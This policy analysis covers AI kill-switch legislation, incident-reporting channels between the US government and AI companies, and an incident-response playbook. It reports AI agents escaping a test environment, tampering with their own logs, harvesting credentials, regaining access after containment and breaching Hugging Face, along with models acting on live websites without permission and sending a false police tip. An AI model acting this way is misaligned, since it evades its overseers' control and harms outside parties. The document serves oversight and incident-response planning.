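Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, then proposed similar powers there and called them a "vital safety net", as reported in ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. By mid-September the government had rejected the idea. Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, quotes the objection that a British switch can't stop a superintelligence created in the United States. That is true, but it doesn't justify leaving a dangerous copy running in Britain. The clause that ministers tabled in October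 covers inspecting and testing AI companies, which could help to prevent an emergency but doesn't replace a power to end one.

### Arguments over a government switch

The sponsors argue that no law requires developers to be able to shut down their models, and that the government has no clear process for ordering a shutdown. They cite a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported guaranteed shutdown capability. That is strong support for requiring companies to have the capability, but voters could want this without wanting a cabinet member to control it.

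Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that proposals for kill switches leave it "dangerously unclear" who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. H.R. 9917 names a decision-maker and lists measures, so the criticism applies best to its trigger. The sponsors can fairly say that an imperfect statute is clearer than the export law officials used in June. But the bill doesn't stop officials from using export law again, so a Secretary who couldn't show a covered incident could ask the Commerce Department to send another letter.

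CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* argues that mandatory switches would threaten critical infrastructure. The Clipper Chip, which the US government promoted in the 1990s, encrypted messages but gave officials a built-in way to read them. Attackers can target that kind of access too, but the comparison is only partly fair because the bill gives the government no remote control over any model. It requires companies to keep the ability to shut down their models, which developers of hosted models already have, as Anthropic showed when it withdrew two models in an evening. The comparison would be much stronger if officials could send a shutdown signal directly to the machines.

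A lawful, justified shutdown could also hurt people if it suddenly stopped a model that helps to run a power grid or direct ambulances. The headline claim of the Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) seems exaggerated for a chatbot, but not for a model like that. Backup systems are the best answer, and the bill mentions them, but somebody has to build and test them before a shutdown is ordered.

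The switch may also fail. Semafor notes that models have already tried to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable a switch. A developer can reduce this risk by stopping the servers directly instead of relying on the model to obey, but that works only while the model is on servers the developer controls. Wintermeier's *Why calling for a ‘kill switch’ is the wrong way to think* argues that the metaphor hides how models work and how they get out of control. These are good reasons not to rely on the switch alone, but they don't count against having one, since it would still stop a model that hadn't escaped.

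AI companies have argued that any slowdown would help Chinese developers, according to The Logic. Mark Beall, head of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, replies that "brakes are the reason cars go fast", arguing that customers will trust systems that somebody can stop. Neither side offers much evidence. A two-week order against one model would hardly decide a technological race, but frequent or unpredictable orders could discourage customers and investors.

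Congress could separate a developer's duty to maintain a shutdown switch from the government's power to order its use. The duty is hard to abuse, and a company with a working switch will often use it without an order. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, plans to introduce a bill that would require developers to build in a shutdown mechanism (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). The power to order a shutdown is easier to abuse, so it needs a tighter trigger, a time limit and faster court review.

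### The bill's prospects in December 2026

H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the new Congress convenes on 3 January. In September, senators of both parties did not expect AI legislation to move soon. Stanciuc quotes Mark Warner, a Democrat, who told the Associated Press that "we never do anything until we have a holy heck moment".

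If the bill doesn't pass in time, it will lapse and Lieu will have to introduce it again. He will be in a stronger position then, because Democrats will control the House and have elected him chair of their caucus, the party's fourth-highest post in the chamber. He also plans to publish a separate bill before the end of the year that would set federal standards for AI safety, testing and disclosure and let states strengthen them. The rival FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting, but one of its sponsors has since outlined a version that would keep stricter state laws.

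## Setting up channels between government and AI companies

The shutdown powers in these bills are useful only if officials hear about an incident in time, and a 15-day reporting deadline doesn't ensure that. A standing channel, set up before any crisis, lets a company and a government warn each other at any hour. The United States has several partial versions, most of which it set up or changed in 2026.

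### What a working channel needs

A channel that works at 3 a.m. on a Sunday has five parts:

- Named contacts on both sides. The company needs someone on call who understands the model and someone who may switch it off. The government needs a duty officer who knows what model weights are. People change jobs, so somebody has to test the numbers every few months.
- Secure means. Attackers inside a company's network can read its email, so the two sides need a line that doesn't run through that network.
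- Agreed severity levels, so that a caller doesn't have to argue about whether the incident is serious.
- Legal cover, so that the company's lawyers don't hold up the call.
- Someone with authority. The duty officer must be able to reach an official who can give an order, or at least make a request that the company will take seriously.

An invented scale shows how severity levels could work:

| Level | Example | When the company calls | Who has to hear about it |
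|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Near-miss | A test agent tries to reach the internet and a firewall stops it | Within a week, in writing | The agency that collects reports |
| 2. Contained | An agent gets out of its test environment and engineers stop it | Within 24 hours | The duty officer |
| 3. Uncontrolled | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control | At once, before anyone knows the cause | An official who can give orders |

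Without a shared scale, government and AI companies may judge the same event very differently. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August 2026. An engineer might call this a harmless test failure, while an official might see an AI system acting without permission on a live government website.

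In October 2026 three federal agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, supplied part of the missing vocabulary. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or human oversight. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new name for AI.) The definition excludes cases where an attacker has tricked the agent. Hoefer notes that an event can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the developer, and that the agencies also want to hear about near-misses. Earlier official thinking focused mainly on threats to AI systems. In a 2024 exercise, CISA concentrated on incidents that endangered AI systems, their data or the systems built on them, according to SecurityWeek.

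### The channels that exist in the United States

The oldest arrangement is with CAISI, the federal body that tests AI. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give its predecessor access to major new models before and after release. By June 2026 CAISI had voluntary agreements with the frontier developers, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places experts in federal offices. Testers and engineers who already know each other would save time in a crisis. But CAISI's job is to evaluate models, and in June its future was in doubt because some of that work seemed to be moving to the National Security Agency (NSA). It was still active in October, under the new name CAISSI, when it helped write the three agencies' practices.

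President Trump's executive order of 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created two more channels. One is a voluntary framework for sharing models before release. A developer can ask whether its model is a "covered frontier model", which the NSA's director decides from a classified test of the model's hacking abilities. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model. A May draft had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

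Early access lets officials learn something about a model before an alarm comes. They still need the alarm, because a model can escape during training, months before anyone plans to release it. The test also covers only hacking, so a model that is dangerous mainly for its knowledge of biology might not qualify. Agencies had until 1 August to design the framework, which was too late for the dispute over Fable 5 in June.

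The order's second channel is an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse", led by the Treasury, for weaknesses in ordinary software. If AI tools at several companies find the same flaw in software that hospitals use, the clearinghouse should confirm the flaw once, decide how urgent it is and help distribute the repair. The channel does not cover a model that has escaped.

Giving this job to the Treasury was unusual. Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* reports that some commentators questioned it because neither AI nor cybersecurity is among the department's core skills. The clearinghouse may also duplicate the work of FS-ISAC, through which financial companies already share warnings. The Treasury did have useful contacts. Horizon's guide says Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent brought together the heads of the largest banks on the day Anthropic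 announced Mythos.

Three days after the order, the president signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), a directive on AI in national security. It gave the NSA's AI Security Center and several departments 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies. The partnerships may include sharing intelligence about threats, attacking models together to find weaknesses, helping to vet staff and making data centres more secure. They are probably the best route for a classified warning that foreign spies are after a company's model weights, but it is less clear that they are a route for news of an accident. NSPM-11 defines "AI incident response" but never uses the term again in its public text, although a classified annex might.

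NSPM-11 also creates a new reason to arrange an emergency contact in advance. It requires the government to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on without federal knowledge and approval. Suppose a developer discovers at midnight that a model the armed forces are using has begun to sabotage its own monitoring. Under such a contract, the developer would need approval before switching off the military's version, so it would have to know who can give that approval at that hour.

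The most practical guide is CISA's AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook of January 2025, which tells companies what to include in a voluntary report, how to mark sensitive information and how the agency may share it. CISA has long experience of taking reports of cyberattacks, but according to Horizon's guide, by June 2026 it had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director.

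The newest body is the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force, which reports to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Within days it told developers to disclose incidents immediately, after Anthropic had reported incidents involving government systems (Curi, Caputo and Fried, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, 2026).

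On 15 October the task force put Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, in charge of building a system for reporting breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force has until about 12 February 2027 to decide how the government should handle AI. The task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but their first meeting discussed no new laws or rules. It is therefore unclear what would happen to a company that did not report a problem, unless the president again used section 705 of the Defense Production Act to make reporting compulsory.

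### Who would take the first call

Until Michael's system is ready, the right contact depends on what has gone wrong. The table lists the most likely contacts, inferred from what each agency does.

| Incident | Likely first contact | Who could then compel action |
|---|---|---|
| A model escapes to rented chips in Ohio | CISA, or the FBI if a crime seems likely | Perhaps a judge, with a warrant; otherwise nobody clearly |
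| Foreign spies steal a model's weights | The FBI or the NSA | The president, under the law on foreign economic threats |
| Someone breaks a released model's safeguards | CAISI under its new name, or the task force | The Commerce Department, for foreign users |
| A model finds a serious flaw in banking software | The Treasury's clearinghouse | Financial regulators, within their own powers |

The official who takes a company's call usually lacks the authority to give orders. In June the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models, although neither the executive order nor NSPM-11 had given its export bureau any task. The first call may also reach an agency that doesn't recognise the problem. Staff at a cloud company who see strange activity can't tell at first whether the cause is a thief, a foreign state or an escaped model, and they should know whom to call without having to identify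 the cause first.

The simplest remedy is one phone number for every kind of AI incident, with a rule that the duty officer must bring in the other agencies within an hour. CISA seems best placed to run it because it has the experience, provided that it gets enough staff. A desk in the White House would be closer to the people with authority, but its staff change with each president and sometimes more often.

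Responsibility is also unclear among companies. A bank's customer-service agent might be built on a developer's model and run on a third company's machines. If the agent starts moving money without authorization, each of the three companies may assume that another has reported it. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the division of responsibility between developers, deployers and users as a subject for future work.

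### Reporting laws as alarms

This comparison covers only whether the reporting laws in California, New York and the European Union would get warnings to officials in time, though the laws also serve other purposes, such as public accountability. The EU's AI Act sets no fixed number of days for reporting, so the EU figures come from its code of practice, which companies can choose to sign.

| | California | New York, from January 2027 | European Union |
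|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Theft of weights or loss of control that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer by its model | Much the same events | Death or serious harm to health, property, the environment or basic rights; disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cyber breaches, including a model copying out its own weights |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cyber breaches, 10 for deaths and 15 for other serious harm |
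| Recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable police or safety agency | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

California's 24-hour rule would give the fastest warning, but few incidents would trigger it. If a model copied itself to machines in Ohio and waited, it wouldn't count as a reportable loss of control because nobody had been injured. The company would have to report it only if the model had deceived its developer to get past controls in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. California also leaves the company to identify the right agency for an urgent report, which would be harder at night.

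The EU's list is the most useful for this case because it covers a model that copies out its own weights, whether or not anyone is hurt. But its five-day deadline is much too long if the copies are spreading. New York's 72-hour deadline is also too long for the 48-hour window in the scenario from Wasil and colleagues, and its reports go to a financial regulator that would have to pass the warning on. A legislature could fix most of these problems by also requiring a short notice within an hour or two for any system that is running where its developer can't stop it.

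Even a very short reporting deadline helps only after the company has noticed the problem. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. According to Hoefer, the company detected this in late September and told the police in early October. With a 24-hour deadline counted from discovery, the police would have been told a few days sooner at most, while better monitoring could have alerted them two months sooner.

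### Antitrust, liability and secrecy

Antitrust law is mainly a problem when companies talk to each other. A developer that tells CISA about an escape runs little antitrust risk. But if three developers agree to cut off the same customer, or to hold back similar models until they have fixed a flaw, a court could treat this as an agreement among competitors to limit supply.

Liability also gives companies' lawyers a reason to delay reports to the government. A candid report sets out what failed, when the company noticed and what its engineers knew. Hoefer points out that this would be useful to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor as well as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. American aviation has partly solved this problem. NASA, which can't fine anyone, collects confidential safety reports, and the aviation regulator normally waives penalties for unintentional violations that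 people report within ten days. A similar scheme for AI could bar courts from using an early warning as evidence against the company that sent it, while letting them use the same facts if they come from another source.

Secrecy laws restrict what the government and AI companies can tell each other. Officials can't pass a classified warning to an engineer who has no security clearance, and many of the engineers who would need the warning are not American citizens, so they generally can't get clearance. A cloud company generally can't volunteer the contents of a customer's files to the government. Federal law makes an exception when the company believes in good faith that there is an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury. The exception would cover an attack on hospitals, but perhaps not a model that has only copied itself.

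The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removes several of these obstacles for cyber threats. It protects companies from lawsuits and antitrust claims when they follow its rules for sharing technical signs of an attack, and it keeps what they send to the government out of public records. The protection probably doesn't cover everything officials would want to know about an AI incident, such as test results showing that a model lies to its monitors. The Act also expired in September 2025, and Congress then revived it only for short periods, so companies can't count on its protection when they need it.

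### Voluntary agreements under section 708

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which never expires, offers broader cover for cooperation between competitors. An agreement goes through four steps:

1. An official with delegated power finds that conditions may directly threaten national defence or preparations for it.
2. The government invites companies to draft an agreement, in meetings that an official chairs and that antitrust officials can monitor.
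3. The Attorney General, after consulting the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, finds that no arrangement less harmful to competition would reasonably do the job.
4. The companies that choose to join carry out the agreement, usually under more detailed plans of action.

A company that keeps to the agreement has a defence against antitrust claims. It also has a defence if a customer sues for breach of contract, as long as the breach resulted mainly from carrying out the agreement during an emergency. In the Ohio example, developers and cloud companies could agree in advance to share the technical signs of an escaped model and to suspend any machine that showed them. The cloud company could then disconnect its customer without being ordered to, and with much less fear of a lawsuit.

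The Covid-19 pandemic shows why the agreement has to be in place before a crisis. President Trump delegated the section 708 power to two cabinet secretaries on 27 March 2020. The disaster agency FEMA's agreement on making and distributing medical supplies took effect 143 days later, on 17 August. The first detailed plan, for protective equipment, followed in December. The Justice Department provided a quicker substitute in April, when it wrote that it didn't intend to challenge five medical distributors for working with FEMA. The department can issue a letter like that within days, but it doesn't stop private lawsuits.

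Under an AI agreement, a few very large companies would decide together whom to cut off, so the agreement should cover only emergencies and require a record of every decision. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force. This could speed up approval, but it means an official who is supposed to protect competition also helps run the policy the agreement would serve.

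### Finding experts within days

A call is of little use if nobody in government understands it. LawAI argues that the government should build surge capacity by arranging to borrow outside specialists, because it can't afford to keep hundreds of them at private-sector salaries for a crisis that may not come, and because the people with the most current knowledge work elsewhere.

The existing routes for bringing company staff into government are poor. One law lets agencies borrow staff and share the cost with their employers, but it excludes for-profit companies, including the frontier AI developers. Agencies can hire consultants from companies, but not for work that regular agency employees already do. A third route, Schedule A, allows a wider range of work but offers no way to share the cost. LawAI found that even these expedited routes usually take three to six months. Security clearance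 for the most sensitive secrets can take six months to more than a year, and past drug use may rule out some candidates.

LawAI's main proposal is a reserve corps whose members are vetted and cleared beforehand, train together and have job protection like that of military reservists. Agencies could also pay outside experts a retainer to be available immediately. NSPM-11 adopts part of the idea by directing the government's personnel office to begin setting up an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of outside experts by early October 2026. It doesn't specify the reserve's size, pay or clearances. Recruitment may be slow, judging by the US Tech Force, another federal programme, which places technologists in agencies for limited periods. It had taken on only 10 people about six months after its launch, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement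 last month* (2026).

A reserve also has inherent conflicts of interest. Many of the best candidates own shares in AI companies, and someone from a rival firm could learn the affected company's secrets. Employers may also refuse to release their experts because they need them during an incident. It would be better to have the affected developer's engineers keep working for the company and to fill the reserve largely from universities, national laboratories and non-profit organisations, whose experts could check what the company reports.

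### A channel that depends on goodwill

Almost every American arrangement between the government and AI companies is voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies signed an accord with Trump in late September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Trump has called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) is more critical, summing up the terms as telling the companies to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

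The government can set up voluntary channels in weeks, and engineers speak more freely to people they trust than to an inspector. Anthropic, for example, reported the visa applications itself. But a company can choose what to disclose, and an official who relies on it for access to models has a reason not to ask awkward questions. Regulatory capture usually begins this way, even when nobody acts corruptly. It would help to rotate the officials who handle each company and to check the company's reports against those of cloud companies, outside testers and whistleblowers.

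Companies may also use the channel against each other. The warning about Fable 5 came from Amazon, which had invested in Anthropic and so had little obvious reason to exaggerate, but the next warning could come from a competitor that would gain from a shutdown. Officials should test such a claim, or at least show the evidence to the accused company, before acting on it.

Disclosure from government to companies is weaker still. In June Anthropic at first received only verbal evidence of the danger, although its engineers were best placed to judge and repair the flaw. The executive order lets agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate" but does not require them to. A company that sends information for a year and gets none back will probably start sending less.

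The government's other dealings with a company can damage the channel too. NSPM-11 directs national security agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* says this targets companies that limit how the government uses their technology, and that many see it as a response to the Pentagon's legal battle over such limits. A developer in such a dispute might reasonably fear that officials would use a frank incident report against it later in the dispute.

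Legislators could reduce the dependence on goodwill by making only the initial report of an emergency compulsory. The company would have to say what is running, where, and whether the company can stop it. The law would penalise companies that fail to report, and bar the use of the report in lawsuits and contract disputes. Sharing test results, research and early access to models could stay voluntary, because a company that resents the government and withholds them for a while would still have to report an escaped model.

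## Responding to an incident, from first report to recovery

Once a warning reaches someone with authority, the company and the government have to respond in a sensible order. Most proposals for AI adapt the standard procedure for cyber incidents. A full playbook has eight steps:

| Step | Decision | Information needed | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Is this signal worth waking someone? | Alerts, logs, calls from victims or cloud companies | Staff see the signal and treat it as routine |
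| Verify | Is it real, and is AI involved? | Records that the AI system can't alter | Waiting for certainty |
| Classify | How bad is it, and does the system resist? | Where it runs, what it can reach, how it reacts | Assuming it is a familiar kind of incident |
| Decide who leads | Who may give orders? | Who controls each machine | Everyone waits for someone else |
| Contain | What should be cut off, and for how long? | Who else depends on it | Cutting too little, or far too much |
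| Remove the cause | Is the threat really gone? | Every copy, stolen password and open flaw | Closing one route and missing the next |
| Restore service | What comes back first? | Test results, a list of essential users | Restarting everything at once |
| Review | What has to change? | Full records, access to staff and models | The company chooses the questions |

In practice the steps overlap, and responders often have to contain an incident before they have verified it.

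The best-documented case is from July 2026, when OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Most of the timings come from a technical report that OpenAI, the company under scrutiny, published in August.

### Noticing the problem

OpenAI had several warnings. In late May an internal team saw agents (models that act by themselves) passing messages through an internal service and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents misusing the same service during a hacking test. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

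RAND had warned in July 2025 that detection depended on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little outside checking. This was true of OpenAI, but better tools alone would not have solved the problem, because the June alert was correct and OpenAI had no firm rule about what should happen after an alert. In early July, the leaders responsible for incidents also didn't understand why the agents' messages mattered, although colleagues had seen them in May.

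Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, using language models to separate real warnings from routine noise in its security data. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attack spread over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day. OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July also fell on weekends.

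To verify an alert, investigators need records they can trust. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, found that the agents had made a large effort to tamper with the logs of their own actions. A developer should therefore send a second copy of its logs to a system that the models under test can't reach.

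### Telling whether AI is the cause

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, failures hit Microsoft's email and office services, American air traffic, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA's internal network. Americans sent the tracking site Downdetector 6.4 million outage reports in a week (Gioino, 2026, *‘The whole internet screams at once’*). Many people suspected AI or a cyberattack. The Trump administration saw "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*).

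AI may still have played an indirect part. AI tools are finding many flaws in software, organisations are rushing to repair them, and a rushed repair can break the system. Senator Mark Warner blamed this rush for the outages, while Downdetector's head of research saw "a bit of a coincidence". McMillan (2026), in *What's Behind the String of Tech Outages Disrupting Business and Travel*, explains that the pressure to repair software quickly has made it hard to tell attacks from the updates meant to stop them. It was reasonable to suspect an attack, because attackers breached an unclassified CIA system at around the same time.

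The right response depends on what caused the incident. If an AI model is attacking a bank's systems, officials may need to cut off the model. If a faulty repair took the systems down, engineers should reverse it, and switching off an AI model would achieve nothing. If an old router failed, they should replace it.

To help separate these cases, responders can ask whether the failure started just after an update, whether reversing the update fixes it, and whether somebody is using stolen passwords. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists signs of an AI-driven attack, such as many actions in parallel, needless repetition and routes that a human attacker wouldn't choose.

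Officials can start restoring services before they know what caused the incident, because a hospital that has lost its records needs them back regardless. Only measures aimed at an AI system have to wait for some evidence that one is involved.

### Deciding what kind of incident it is

RAND found in 2025 that there were no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It recommended that developers write escalation procedures, train staff to use them, and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. These recommendations are sound, but they do not specify what the thresholds should be.

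Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, concentrated on defining loss of control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) grades incidents by severity and persistence, from deviation to bounded and then strict loss of control. Its practical advice is mostly about prevention, such as limiting where people deploy a system and what they permit it to do. It is more useful than RAND's work for describing a crisis, but less useful for deciding who should do what in one.

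Building on Apollo's idea of sorting incidents, Gruetzemacher divides them into accidental and adversarial and matches each type with a response. In an accidental incident, people lose control because of how they have connected AI systems or come to depend on them. For example, trading programs might react to each other faster than anyone can intervene, and disconnecting them stops the problem. In an adversarial incident, the AI system itself works to undermine human control and adapts to what responders do.

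Circuit-breakers suit accidental incidents because they are automatic, ready in advance and easy to reset. Stock exchanges use them to halt trading when prices fall very fast. A circuit-breaker that fails should leave the system disconnected. Adversarial incidents call for planned escalation, in which harsher steps require approval from people with more authority. Those people keep each step in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

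Gruetzemacher also sets out three classes of severity, based on how much infrastructure the response has to disrupt:

| Class | Extent of disruption | Accidental incident | Adversarial incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one data centre | Automatic kill switches, human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems |
| 1 | Significant limits on critical infrastructure | Emergency shutdown of AI systems across a country, splitting up networks | Cutting off networks and computing power |
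| 2 | Widespread shutdown of critical infrastructure | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries | Turning off power and factories despite catastrophic side effects |

In the last row, Gruetzemacher lists circuit-breakers for Class 2, but he also writes that automatic measures generally don't suit it because a false alarm would do so much harm. His caution seems right, and a person should decide whether to trigger a circuit-breaker unless nobody is left who can.

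The July incident falls in Class 0, since OpenAI could contain it by restricting its own systems. It is much harder to say whether it was accidental. The models were trying to pass a test, not to escape human control for its own sake. But they acted as an adversary would, rebuilding their access whenever defenders closed one path, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*.

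Responders can rarely establish a model's motive in the first hour, but they can see whether it finds a new route after they block the old one. Classifying incidents by that behaviour would be more practical than classifying them by motive, as would assuming resistance until evidence suggests otherwise. That assumption has little downside for Class 0 measures. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of his framework and acknowledges that he doesn't explain how to tell the two types apart.

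### Who knew, and when

| Who | When they learned | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's on-call staff | 27 June | Agents were misusing an internal service |
| Hugging Face | By 16 July | An AI system of unknown origin had broken in |
| The FBI | Before OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the attack | Hugging Face had been attacked |
| OpenAI's investigators | 20 July | Their own models were probably responsible |
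| The public | 21 July | OpenAI's models were responsible |
| The White House technology adviser | By 23 July | OpenAI's account of the incident |

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had collected, and Hugging Face confirmed that its attacker had taken the same passwords.

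Accounts differ on when OpenAI realised what had happened. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* reports that two people told Reuters it was after the announcement of 16 July, while OpenAI's report gives 20 July. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is fair for the activity on its own network, but Hugging Face had found, stopped and announced the break-in by then.

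Each company led the response on its own machines, which made sense because each could switch them off, but nobody was in charge of the whole incident. A government lead could have asked the large AI developers on 16 July to check whether the attacker was theirs. OpenAI might then have found the answer a few days earlier.

Federal officials mostly monitored the incident. Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, Trump's technology adviser, was following the situation. On 31 July, members of both parties on a House subcommittee asked for a briefing and expressed concern that OpenAI "seemingly failed to detect and disrupt this activity in real time", in a letter published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026). On 4 August, officials gave AI companies a preview of their voluntary scheme for reviewing new models,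 Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP*. Later that month, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

No federal order to OpenAI became public, although in June the government had forced two Anthropic models offline over a jailbreak that had done no known damage. The lighter response is defensible because OpenAI was cooperating and its responders were already shutting things down. But officials had only the company's word for this. They should at least have asked for a list of every running copy of the models and had an independent party confirm the shutdown.

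### Cutting off the system

At 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised another alert. Responders began to stop the hacking tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In between, the agents read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's systems, including login details for the monitoring tool.

OpenAI then shut off more and more:

- On 20 July it blocked the hacking test completely, initially cut its research workloads off from outside networks, and removed the service the agents had misused.
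- By 23 July it had reportedly shut down all work with the family of research models mainly responsible, and locked away their weights.
- On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main research model and of models derived from it.
- On 29 July it shut down one more version from the same family, which it had missed.

The last item shows why a developer needs an up-to-date list of every copy it is running. The company's public products stayed available throughout, so customers experienced little of the disruption.

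OpenAI has since adopted a rule for serious alerts. Its new monitors, which read the models' written reasoning, should notify staff within 30 minutes. If the staff can't conclusively rule out a real problem in another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. Had this rule been followed for the alert of 19 July, the tests would have stopped by about 13:03, an hour and forty minutes before the agents read the secrets. The company is also working on a true circuit-breaker, which would end tests automatically when nobody answers.

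### When switching off does more harm

Pausing a laboratory test only delays a company's research, but shutting down a model that hospitals or banks use could disrupt their services. The November outages were not shutdowns, but they delayed bank payments and grounded aircraft, which gives some idea of the effects of a sudden loss of service. Gruetzemacher warns that losing digital infrastructure for days could cause supply chains to collapse.

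His rule is that the threshold for a measure should be roughly in line with the damage the measure itself would cause. As he puts it, officials would act once the damage from the incident exceeds that level. Taken literally this is too late for an incident that spreads quickly, so they should use the damage they expect to avoid. A measure is then worth taking if

rD > C

where r is the chance that the alarm is real, D is the damage the measure would prevent if it is, and C is the damage the measure would do.

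Suppose there is a 10% chance that an escaped model is running somewhere in a group of data centres that also serves hospitals. If closing the whole group would do $500 million of damage, closing it is justified only if it would prevent more than $5 billion of damage should the model be there. If disconnecting only the suspicious customer would do $1 million of damage, that threshold falls to $10 million. Officials who can target their response this narrowly can therefore act much earlier, on weaker evidence.

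Shutting down a model can also weaken defenses against cyberattacks. On 14 July the White House launched Gold Eagle, its clearinghouse for software flaws. S&P Global reports that it uses frontier models such as Anthropic's Mythos. If officials took Mythos offline during a wave of attacks, they would slow the software fixes that hospitals and power companies were waiting for.

Hugging Face faced a small version of this problem. When its staff tried to use leading commercial models to analyse the attack, safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on their own machines. It helped them work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

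### Fallback systems

Hugging Face advises that, before an incident, defenders choose and test a model they can run on their own hardware. Running the model themselves also keeps any stolen passwords in the evidence from being sent to an outside company. A hospital could do the same, but it would need the chips to run the model and someone who knows how.

The alternatives have weaknesses too. An earlier model from the same developer is easy to switch to, but this doesn't help if the order covers that model or it has the same fault. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for instance, could not safely have replaced each other if the fault had been in the model they share. A rival's model avoids that problem, but the rival may not have enough capacity if thousands of customers switch in the same hour. Staff can go back to paper and telephones only if they still practise working that way.

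A hospital should therefore decide how quickly staff must be able to take over each task a model does. A pharmacist has to be able to take over drug-dose checks within minutes, but discharge letters can wait until Monday. Regulators could require operators of essential services to list these tasks and their takeover times, and to test the takeover.

Fallbacks also affect the decision to shut down. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to take a drastic step if they know the country can bear it, and he gives priority to food, medicines and electricity. A good fallback lowers C in the inequality. It is valuable even to a government that is sceptical of shutdown powers, because it helps just as much in an outage with an ordinary cause, such as a broken router.

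### Making sure the threat is gone

In early July OpenAI lifted containment before it had removed the cause. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken control of the internal service. They took the service offline, cancelled the agents' login details and blocked the flaws they knew about. OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and early on 8 July agents reached the internet again by another route.

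On 19 July a different OpenAI model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. The safest course is to assume that the system has copied every password and key it could have reached, and to replace them all.

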